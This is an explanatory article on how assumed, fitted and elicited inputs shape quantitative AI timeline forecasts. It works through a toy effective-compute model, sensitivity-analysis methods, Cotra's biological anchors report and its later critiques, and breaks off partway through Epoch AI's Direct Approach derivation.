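# Assumed and fitted numbers in quantitative AI forecasts and risk models

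## Assumed, fitted and elicited numbers, and how sensitivity analysis tests them

Quantitative AI forecasts are models that use a list of input numbers to estimate when AI will be able to do most of the work that people now do, how fast it will improve after that, or how likely it is to cause serious harm. They range from a single multiplication to economic simulations with dozens of inputs.

Almost all quantitative AI forecasts and risk models mix numbers estimated from data with numbers that the modelers chose. Such choices are hard to avoid. For example, a model of when AI will be able to do a scientist's job may need a figure for the computing power it takes to train such an AI, and no dataset contains that figure. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI timelines, warns that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

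Readers can't tell from a forecast alone whether its inputs were assumed or fitted to data. A forecast of 2032 could rest on ten years of measurements or on a hunch. So a reader wants to know where each input came from and how much the forecast changes when that input changes. Assuming a number does little harm if the forecast barely depends on it, but even careful fitting can lead to a large error if the equation is wrong.

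### A toy forecast

A small invented forecast is enough to show most of the difficulties. A modeller wants to know how many years remain until AI reaches some milestone, and believes that the obstacle is *effective compute*: the computing power that goes into training an AI, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the old performance with half the computation, effective compute has doubled, even though nobody bought a chip. The quantities are huge, so modellers count in orders of magnitude, that is, in factors of ten. The forecast is then one division:

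years to milestone = gap in effective compute ÷ yearly growth in effective compute

The modeller assumes that the milestone requires a million times today's effective compute, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by about 1 order of magnitude a year, so the forecast is 6 years.

The growth figure is based on published estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that compute budgets for notable AI models have grown about 4.1 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, or multiply it by about 2.7 a year. The product of the two rates is about 11, a little over one order of magnitude a year. The gap of 6, by contrast, is the modeller's choice, and another modeller could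 pick 3 or 9 without contradicting any observation.

### How a number gets into a model

*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) sorts the constants in policy models into four types: exact ones such as π, fixed ones such as the acceleration of gravity at a given place, ones the modeller chooses in advance, and ones the modeller calibrates against historical data. AI forecasts contain very few constants of the first two types, so it helps to divide the rest more finely, into numbers that are measured, fitted, carried over, elicited or stipulated.

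A *measured* number comes from direct observation, such as a count of the chips in a data centre. It can be wrong if the instrument is imprecise or the sample is unrepresentative, but it doesn't depend on a theory of AI progress.

To produce a *fitted estimate*, the modeller writes down an equation with unknown constants, then searches for the values that bring it closest to the data. Ho and colleagues did this with about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, training data, publication date and score on standard texts. From the scatter in the data, they could calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months around the doubling time of 8.4 months. In the toy forecast, with compute budgets still growing 4.1 times a year, that interval gives yearly growth of 0.9 to 1.3 orders of magnitude and an answer between 4.5 and 6.9 years.

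When the right data do not exist, modellers sometimes *carry over* a number from data on something similar. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) put the doubling time for image-recognition algorithms at 8.95 months, with a wide interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. A modeller who used that figure for language models would have come close to the later direct estimate, but would still have been assuming that vision and language progress at similar rates. The published interval does not account for the chance that they do not. Every forecast that extends a past trend also carries over a number, from the years in the data to the years ahead.

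An *elicited judgement* comes from asking people. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* defines structured expert elicitation as a quantitative process for capturing experts' beliefs. It reviews the available methods and reports a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice an organiser has to make. In the toy example, the modeller might ask twenty AI researchers for the size of the gap and use the median reply. The spread of replies would give a range, but only a range of opinion. If the researchers had all relied on the same few sources, they would agree closely and might all be wrong.

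The remaining category is the *stipulated assumption*, a value, weight or equation that the modeller chose without estimating it from data. The 6 in the toy model is one, and so is any range the modeller puts around it. No data produced the range "between 3 and 9", even though it looks like the confidence interval on the doubling time. Walker and colleagues ask modellers to estimate the uncertainty in such values from prior experience. That is sound advice where such experience exists, but nobody has yet observed an AI crossing the milestone, so modellers have none to draw on here.

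### Choices that usually go without a label

A table of inputs lists parameters. Several decisions that shape the answer tend not to be in it.

One is the *functional form*, the shape of equation the modeller chooses before fitting anything. The toy's division works only if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, and the error range on the growth rate is calculated on that assumption. Walker and colleagues make the general point that considering only statistical error presupposes that the model's relationships describe the world reasonably well and that the calibration data represent the circumstances in which the model will be used. If either condition fails, a deeper kind of uncertainty matters more than statistical error.

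A modeller who is unsure about the shape can run several and average the results, but the average needs *weights*. In an alternative version of the toy model, growth starts at 1 order of magnitude a year and fades at a continuous rate of 10% a year, so closing the same gap takes 9.2 years. With 70% of the weight on steady growth and 30% on fading growth, the average is 7.0 years; with the weights reversed, it is 8.2. Modellers usually have no data to support weights like these, even when both equations contain fitted constants.

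*Independence* between inputs is easier to overlook. The toy model adds growth in compute budgets to growth from algorithms as though either could change without the other. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. They reconstructed past algorithmic progress in language models from experiments on small models, extrapolated to the scale of 2023. They attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations that improve efficiency more at larger compute. If that is right, gains in training efficiency come partly from training at larger scale. Suppose investment slows and the yearly growth of compute budgets, in orders of magnitude, halves. If algorithmic progress is independent of compute, the toy model's answer rises to about 8 years. In the extreme case where all algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, it rises to about 11.5.

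The toy model also omits factors such as electricity shortages, investors losing patience, regulation, and AI that speeds up the research. Walker and colleagues observe that subjectivity enters early, when modellers decide which elements belong in the analysis. An omitted factor has no value or range, so a test that varies the listed inputs will not show its effect.

### One input at a time, and all at once

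Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or equations to see how much the output changes. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, though many modellers confuse the two. Uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain the prediction is, while sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty.

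The most common method varies one input at a time, moving it to each end of its range while holding the others at their central values. In the toy model, varying growth by 20% either way gives 5 to 7.5 years, and varying the gap by 3 orders of magnitude either way gives 3 to 9 years. The gap matters more, and anyone can check the calculations.

What this procedure never does is move both together. With a gap of 9 and growth of 0.8 the answer is 11.25 years; with a gap of 3 and growth of 1.2 it is 2.5. Both combinations lie inside the stated ranges and neither appears in the test. The neglected territory expands quickly as inputs multiply. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible input values as a cube. One-at-a-time changes stay inside the largest ball that fits in it, which fills about half of a three-dimensional cube but only a quarter of one percent of a ten-dimensional one. They reviewed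 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found at least 57 that had moved one input at a time in a nonlinear model, where the method is unsound. (The toy is nonlinear too, since it divides one input by the other.)

*Monte Carlo simulation* tests combinations of inputs, including the extreme ones, by running the model thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from its range. In this example, the gap is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 9, growth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, and the two are drawn independently. The median answer is still 6 years, and 80% of the runs give between about 3.6 and 8.7 years.

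Those percentages depend on the assumption that gap and growth are independent, as well as on their ranges. With the same ranges, the middle 80% of runs would widen to 3.1–10 years if large gaps always came with slow growth, and narrow to 4.3–7.2 years if they always came with fast growth.

A Monte Carlo run shows how wide the output is. *Variance-based analysis* divides that width among the inputs. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a standard measure of spread, and the method computes two numbers for each input, known as Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output *Y* and an input *X*, the first-order index is

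S = Var( E[*Y* | *X*] ) ÷ Var(*Y*)

The first-order index for the gap is calculated by fixing the gap at some value, averaging the answer over all growth rates, and repeating this for every possible gap. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. It is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true gap. The total index adds the variance that arises from an input's interactions with the others. It is also the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true value of every input except that one.

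For the toy model with independent inputs, the first-order index is 0.85 for the gap and 0.14 for growth. The remaining 0.01 comes from interaction, because an extra order of magnitude in the gap adds more years when growth is slow. The total indices are 0.86 and 0.15, which sum to slightly more than 1 because both include the interaction. An input with a small first-order index and a large total index matters mainly in combination with other inputs, and a one-at-a-time test could miss it.

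### What the ranges and the equation decide in advance

All of these figures depend on the ranges the modeller supplied. Suppose a more confident modeller puts the gap between 5.5 and 6.5 and changes nothing else. The middle 80% of runs now falls between 5.1 and 7.2 years, so the forecast looks much better. The first-order indices also reverse, to 0.85 for growth and 0.14 for the gap. A reader would conclude that the fitted growth rate drives the result and that the assumed gap hardly matters, even though nobody has learned anything new about the gap. Fixing the gap at exactly 6 would give it an index of zero, although it is the most doubtful number in the model.

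Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the econometrician Edward Leamer, warn that honest input ranges may produce an inconveniently wide output range, and that modellers may then "massage" the inputs until the output looks respectable. Where a model feeds into policy, they want an analyst to check whether someone has inflated or deflated the input uncertainties. A ranking of inputs therefore applies only within the stated ranges. Data limit the range of a fitted input to some extent, but for an assumed input the reader has to judge whether the range is believable before giving the ranking much weight.

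The same limit applies to the equation. EPA's *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines sensitivity analysis broadly enough to include changes to a model's assumptions, boundaries and functional form. In the toy such a change is easy to make. If growth starts at 1 order of magnitude a year and fades at a continuous rate *k*, total progress after *t* years is

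(1 − e^(−*kt*)) ÷ *k*

With *k* at 10% a year, the gap of 6 orders of magnitude closes in 9.2 years. With *k* at 20%, progress levels off at 5 orders of magnitude, so AI never reaches the milestone. If growth instead speeds up by 10% a year, the gap closes in 4.7 years. Monte Carlo runs on the original division could not have produced "never", because dividing a positive gap by positive growth always gives a finite number of years.

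### Equations that agree about the past

Data often cannot settle which equation is right, because of a problem that statisticians call identifiability. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, distinguish two kinds. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its value uniquely. It is practically identifiable if the noisy data available are enough to estimate it with reasonable accuracy.

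The toy model can fail in both ways. If the modeller sees only total growth in effective compute, 0.6 from hardware plus 0.4 from algorithms looks the same as 0.5 plus 0.5, and more data on the total will never separate them. Steady and fading growth produce different curves, but the difference is tiny at first. With fading at 10%, the curves are 5% apart after one year and 21% apart after five. Ordinary noise hides the 5% gap but may not hide the 21% gap.

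Epidemiologists have studied this problem because early outbreaks look exponential but often are not. Their generalized-growth model sets the rate of new cases to *rC^p*, where *C* is the number of cases so far and *r* is a growth rate. Growth is exponential when *p* is 1 and slower than exponential when *p* is lower, so modelers can estimate *p* from data instead of choosing between equations in advance. In *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, the first ten days of case reports gave a confidence interval for *p* from about 0.5 to 1.0, too wide to tell whether the epidemic was exponential. With twenty or more days of reports, the estimate settled near 0.6, clearly below the exponential value of 1.

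A small error in the assumed shape of a growth curve quickly becomes a large forecast error. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated outbreaks with *p* at 0.96, just short of exponential, and fitted an exponential curve to the first 15 days. Its forecasts for the next 15 days quickly diverged from the simulated outbreaks. Starting from one case, at the growth rate they used, the equation gives about 217 cases on day 15 and about 18,000 on day 30. An exponential curve that matches it on days 0 and 15 gives about 47,000 on day 30.

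AI forecasting has a similar dispute. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI models complete half the time, and fits an exponential trend to it. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a model built from sigmoids, S-shaped curves that level off, to the same data. The two projections stayed close until about July 2026 and then diverged, and Ge and colleagues accept that data alone cannot rule out either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This second point is a good reason to distrust any particular fitted ceiling, but it also weakens the first, since data from only the early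 part of an S-curve would show no slowing either.

Adding parameters does not solve the problem. Walker and colleagues warn that a complicated model can match its calibration data very closely even when the data contain too little information to determine its parameters. A longer record, a second dataset that the modeller did not use for fitting, or knowledge of the mechanism helps. In AI forecasting, however, forecasters often disagree about the mechanism.

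### Where fitting shades into judgement

The labels "fitted" and "assumed" are useful, but a number can be both, as the doubling time of 8.4 months is. Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by a constant factor each year, then estimated that factor from the data. They tested around 90 specifications, checking each on data held back from the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-back data. Versions in which progress changes how performance scales with size explained between 88% and 91%, so the data are consistent with the constant-factor assumption but don't establish it.

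The data themselves can bias a fit. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that part of an algorithm's quality does not show up in such a dataset, and that developers may take this hidden quality into account when deciding how much compute to use. The fit then cannot cleanly separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Gundlach and colleagues say that correcting for this might reduce the estimated 22,000-fold progress between 2012 and 2023 by about a factor of ten. Spread over eleven years, that would move the toy forecast from 6 years to roughly 6.5. They also raise a more basic objection, that when gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline, and can look exponential against one and zero against another. An interval of 5 to 14 months does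 not account for the choice of baseline.

This also happens outside AI. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their results still varied.

Judgements can incorporate a good deal of data. A researcher who has read Ho and colleagues, discounts their estimate for selection bias and answers "0.9 orders of magnitude a year" is giving an opinion, but published measurements constrain it. Much less evidence constrains the same researcher's opinion about the gap. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends elicitation not only for a model's quantities but also for its boundaries, structure and assumptions, which a table of inputs omits. An elicited growth rate may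 therefore deserve more trust than a fitted one whose equation nobody questioned, and a reader cannot judge how well supported a number is from the label "expert estimate" or "fitted to data" alone.

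## Biological anchors: a forecast built on an assumed training requirement

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) has the same structure as the toy forecast, with a gap in effective compute and a rate at which the gap closes. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was 2050.

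Cotra measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra based the size of her gap on estimates of the human brain, whereas the toy's modeller simply picked a number. Most of her report concerns the *training requirement*, the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.

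### From a brain to a training requirement

For her main estimates Cotra used one equation:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP^α*

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is about 10^15 FLOP per second, and she set *F* ten times higher, at 10^16. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, explains the factor of ten in his summary *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) as an allowance for digital brains being less efficient than biological ones.

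*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire and how fast people read, speak and react. Together these ranges imply 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. For simplicity she gave *P* the same distribution as *F*, shifted down by a factor of about 30, which centres it on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

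The term *KP^α* gives the number of training examples. Cotra set *α* at about 0.8, based largely on published experiments with language models. At that value, a model a thousand times larger needs about 250 times as many examples.

The remaining term, *H*, is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of work it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about one second for predicting the next word of a text, but might be months for learning to run a research project. Cotra called *H* "my biggest source of uncertainty" and found every value from one second to several years plausible. Since *H* is a multiplier, raising it from one second to one year raises the training requirement about 30 million times. According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious. One reason is that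 long tasks may break down into short ones. For example, a model trained only to write a good next sentence could write a whole essay by repeating that step.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra did not settle on one horizon. She split the range into three bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand, and treated each as a separate hypothesis. Three further hypotheses start from other biological quantities. The table gives the median requirement for each, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, set them out in a 2022 summary, together with the weights in Cotra's model. (Epoch AI's summary has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round.)

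| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | *H* from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | *H* from 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | *H* from 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 15% |
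| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. None of these weights come from data. When the anchors are ordered by size, the median falls in the medium-horizon band, between 11 and 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

These numbers are based less on biology than the name suggests. Thirty-two years of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to about 10^24 FLOP, but the lifetime anchor has a median of 10^28. Most of the difference is judgement. According to Epoch AI, the figure was raised because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and because a requirement near 10^24 would mean that existing systems had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly weren't. These are sensible reasons to raise the number, but they don't determine by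 how much.

### From a requirement to a date

Three trends then close the gap. Better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until the total reduction reaches 2 to 5 orders of magnitude. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by 6 orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 to 2.5 years until it hits 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a cap that Cotra based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

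For each year, the model compares the computation a developer could buy with the distribution of requirements to calculate the probability that it would be enough. With Cotra's best guesses, that probability is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also expected the model to overstate the probability in the near term, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and understate it in the long term, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

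### What Cotra fitted, extrapolated and stipulated

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training data with model size | exponent *α* of 0.8 | Fitted to experiments on far smaller models |
| Algorithmic progress | halving in 2 to 3.5 years | Fitted to image classifiers, then slowed by judgement |
| Price of computation | halving in 2.5 years | Extrapolated, as a compromise between two past trends |
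| Growth of the largest economy | 3% a year | Extrapolated |
| Computation per subjective second | 10^16 FLOP | Brain estimates, times a stipulated 10 |
| Parameters | 3 × 10^14 | Ratio in existing networks, with a stipulated shift |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling in 2 to 2.5 years | Stipulated |
| Horizon length | 1 to 1 billion seconds | Stipulated |
| Weights and ceilings | various | Stipulated |

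Cotra derived the doubling time for spending from two judgements rather than from a measured trend. She expected spending of $1 billion on a final training run in 2025, and reasoned that by 2040 a company could borrow and spend enough to put about $100 billion into one.

The exponent relating training data to model size, the one input with a clear statistical basis, was soon out of date. In 2022, new experiments known as the Chinchilla results indicated that training data should grow in proportion to model size, an exponent of 1. A model a thousand times larger would then need a thousand times the data, rather than the roughly 250 times implied by Cotra's exponent.

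Cotra was unusually frank about the uncertainty in her estimates. She described her hardware forecasts as "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because industry experts publish detailed forecasts that she had not read. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the data. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called its estimates "very much in flux" and asked people not to share its key graphs without context. Her model came with a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own values.

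Her warnings are mostly about how much work went into a number, and less about how far an error in it would move the forecast date. A reader could learn that algorithmic progress was the least researched component without learning that it might shift the date by decades. The warnings are also in the text of a report more than 200 pages long, and people can easily quote the probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 without them.

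### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. Three of the questions were similar to inputs in Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), written with the institute, Hadshar replaced Cotra's numbers with the superforecasters' median answers.

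| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The tournament's questions only loosely match what Cotra estimated. For instance, the tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The tournament's question on algorithms covered one image-recognition benchmark, and only up to 2030.

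With the new numbers, the probability for 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median moved to around 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed more to this change than any other replacement. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this had little effect, probably in part because the model assumes a ceiling on algorithmic gains. At one halving every 1.6 years, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its ceiling of 3 orders of magnitude in 16 years, and after that a faster rate makes no difference. Hadshar also tried a slower halving time of 2.72 years, and the results barely changed.

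The tournament had no question about the training requirement, so the exercise kept Cotra's distribution for it, along with her weights and ceilings, and tested the less contentious inputs. Hadshar stresses that the model is very sensitive to that distribution, and that with a low enough requirement even the superforecasters' inputs would be consistent with very short timelines.

With the swapped inputs, the model produced about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly in a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median answer of 3.75%.

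The replaced inputs account for only part of that difference. For 2100, Cotra's inputs give 78%, the superforecasters' inputs give 60%, and their direct answer was about 3%, so changing the inputs covers 18 of the 75 percentage points between Cotra's model and the superforecasters' own view. The other 57 come from things the swap did not change. The superforecasters may have thought the training requirement too low, or doubted that affordable computation would be enough to produce transformative AI. Some of the gap also comes from the survey's definition, which counted AI as transformative only if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year. The same people gave a 13% chance by 2070 to "artificial general intelligence", which the survey defined more broadly, as cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labour or an equally profound transformation. Nobody asked the superforecasters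 which of these reasons applied, so the gap is not evidence for any particular alternative training requirement.

It also doesn't settle who was right. The superforecasters' direct answers were not fully coherent, because they gave such growth a 3.75% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, although the second period contains the first. On spending, the median of about thirty people's judgements did worse than the one person's judgement it replaced. Hadshar reports that by 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected for 2024. On algorithms, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found a halving time of about nine months, which was shorter than either side had assumed, though the superforecasters were closer.

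### Cotra's revision

Cotra's August 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The first reason she listed was a change in the target. In 2020 she had pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because that would speed up everything else. A narrower job needs a smaller model and shorter training tasks, so both *F* and *H* came down. She had also assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which pointed to long horizons, but she no longer thought such efficiency was necessary. She gave explicit weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain with a horizon of about one second.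 All of these are changes to assumed inputs, and they came more from argument than from measurement.

One correction did concern a measurable quantity, the computation available per dollar in 2020, which Cotra had put at 10^17 FLOP. She had used an older chip as her reference, ignored the discounts that big companies get, and assumed that developers used less of their chips' capacity than they soon did. Together, these choices made her estimate nearly ten times too low. At the model's pace of progress, a tenfold increase takes about three years.

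She wrote that she "didn't put very much thought into" the trendlines for algorithms, hardware and spending. She now expected rising investment and AI that helps with research to push progress above its past rate. She did not list a higher estimate of the past rate of algorithmic progress among her reasons.

### The error in algorithmic progress

In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the forecast's error mainly to that rate. By his account, Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she left out the growing length of training runs, which adds to total computation. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%, a tripling.

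Cotra had started from a fitted estimate by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the computation required halved every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, arguing that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

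So the faulty number was part data and part judgement, and it is possible to divide the blame. In proportional terms, about a third of the shortfall comes from Cotra's adjustment, which went in the wrong direction. The other two thirds were there before she touched the number, because progress on image classifiers was slower than progress at the frontier of AI. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few large savings left, and that later research found the apparent speed of progress to differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The fit itself may have been perfectly sound. The assumption that failed was that it would carry over. (The "actual" 200% is a fitted estimate as well, and Gundlach and colleagues' objection that such rates depend on the choice of baseline applies to it.)

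According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times a year. He draws on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which finds a wider gap for Tom Davidson's takeoff model, with growth of about 2.5 times a year expected and about 12 observed. Davidson's model reuses Cotra's training requirement. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply growth of between 2.1 and 2.5 times a year. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 33 years to close at 2.3 times a year and less than 12 years at 10.7 times a year.

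When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of about 2030. Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to present expectations, but this is doubtful for her model as she built it. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its ceiling on algorithmic progress in a little over six years. After that, only cheaper hardware and higher spending can close the gap between available and required compute. Getting Alexander's result would therefore have meant raising the ceiling as well as the rate, and the ceiling was an assumption that attracted far less attention.

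Most of the errors found so far are in inputs that had some connection to data: the rate of algorithmic progress, the price of computation in 2020, and the length of training runs. The stipulated inputs are not necessarily more accurate. Researchers can already check a growth rate against data, but they cannot show that a training requirement is wrong until somebody trains a transformative model or uses the required amount of computation without getting one.

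### How well the framework held up

Alexander argues that Cotra was right about the assumptions her critics attacked: that AI would keep improving mainly through more computation, that better algorithms would multiply the effect of that computation, and that progress would be smooth enough to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the method, expected some shift in approach to make such calculations obsolete, but as of early 2026 Alexander saw no such shift. He therefore attributes the forecast's wrong date to a wrong input rather than to the model's structure.

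The evidence for the first part is good. The second part relies on the corrected date of 2030, which Alexander finds plausible because it matches what other forecasters now expect. Agreement with other forecasts cannot confirm the training requirement, and Alexander allows that the anchors may have averaged out to something reasonable by luck.

He also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, since keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days leaves the estimates almost unchanged. But that anchor sits near the middle of Cotra's distribution, so the test removes the spread without moving the centre. Moving the centre from the short-horizon to the long-horizon anchor adds 5 orders of magnitude, which takes about 14 years to cover at growth of 2.3 times a year and about 5 years at 10.7 times. The requirement therefore mattered a great deal in the model Cotra published,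 and it matters less now because the gap is closing faster.

Cotra's *H* applies to training, while METR tests finished models. A model trained on short steps may still complete long tasks, as in the example of the essay written sentence by sentence. METR's newer measurements, which show AI completing tasks that take people hours, therefore do not necessarily rule out the anchor based on seconds, although Alexander concludes that they do.

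Karnofsky offers a different defence of the model, stated in his title, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the alternative settings that Cotra published. The conservative version has a median of 2090 and still gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100, while the aggressive version has a median of 2040. The model is therefore a fairly robust argument that transformative AI is more likely than not this century, provided one accepts that enough computation would suffice. It did worse at the early end, where Cotra's best-guess version gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that Alexander describes as the median view in 2026.

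Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a likely cause in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Cotra gave the training requirement a wide distribution but entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single values. The range of dates therefore left out uncertainty about how fast the gap would close, and a variance-based analysis of the model would have given algorithmic progress a sensitivity index of zero. Hobbhahn's adapted version, which assumed faster algorithmic progress among other changes, produced shorter timelines. By December 2023 he had moved his own median to 2030 or earlier.

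## Epoch's Direct Approach: a fitted scaling law and one polled parameter

The training requirement was the most contentious part of Cotra's biological anchors model. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI tried to derive it from language models instead of brains. They asked how much computation it would take to train a model whose writing a trained judge could not distinguish from a human expert's, and assumed that such a model would be at least as competent as the expert. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach and combined it with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

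### From training loss to a length of text

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* measures how much the tokens that actually follow surprise it, on average. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted an equation to their losses, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they built with its help:

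*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N^α* + *B* ÷ *D^β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters on the right are fitted constants. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving *E*. Barnett and Besiroglu treat *E* as the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove. The rest of the loss, *L* − *E*, then measures how much the model's text differs from real text.

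It also measures how quickly a perfect judge could catch the model. Such a judge knows how likely the human and the model each are to produce every token, and updates the odds after each one. On a logarithmic scale the evidence builds up at about *L* − *E* per token, so a judge who starts at even odds and stops at *r* to 1 needs about ln *r* ÷ (*L* − *E*) tokens. Real judges miss things. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person gathers evidence *s* times more slowly, which stretches the length to

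*k* = *s* × ln *r* ÷ (*L* − *E*)

They call *s* the slowdown factor. The last step is to replace the loss with computation. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, works out that if a developer divides a training budget of *C* FLOP between model size and data in the best way, the original Chinchilla constants give

*L* − *E* = 1070 ÷ *C*^0.154

Combining the two equations gives the training requirement for any chosen length of text:

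*C* = (1070 × *k* ÷ (*s* × ln *r*))^6.5

Because the exponent is 6.5, doubling the length of text (*k*) or halving the slowdown factor (*s*) multiplies the requirement by about 90.

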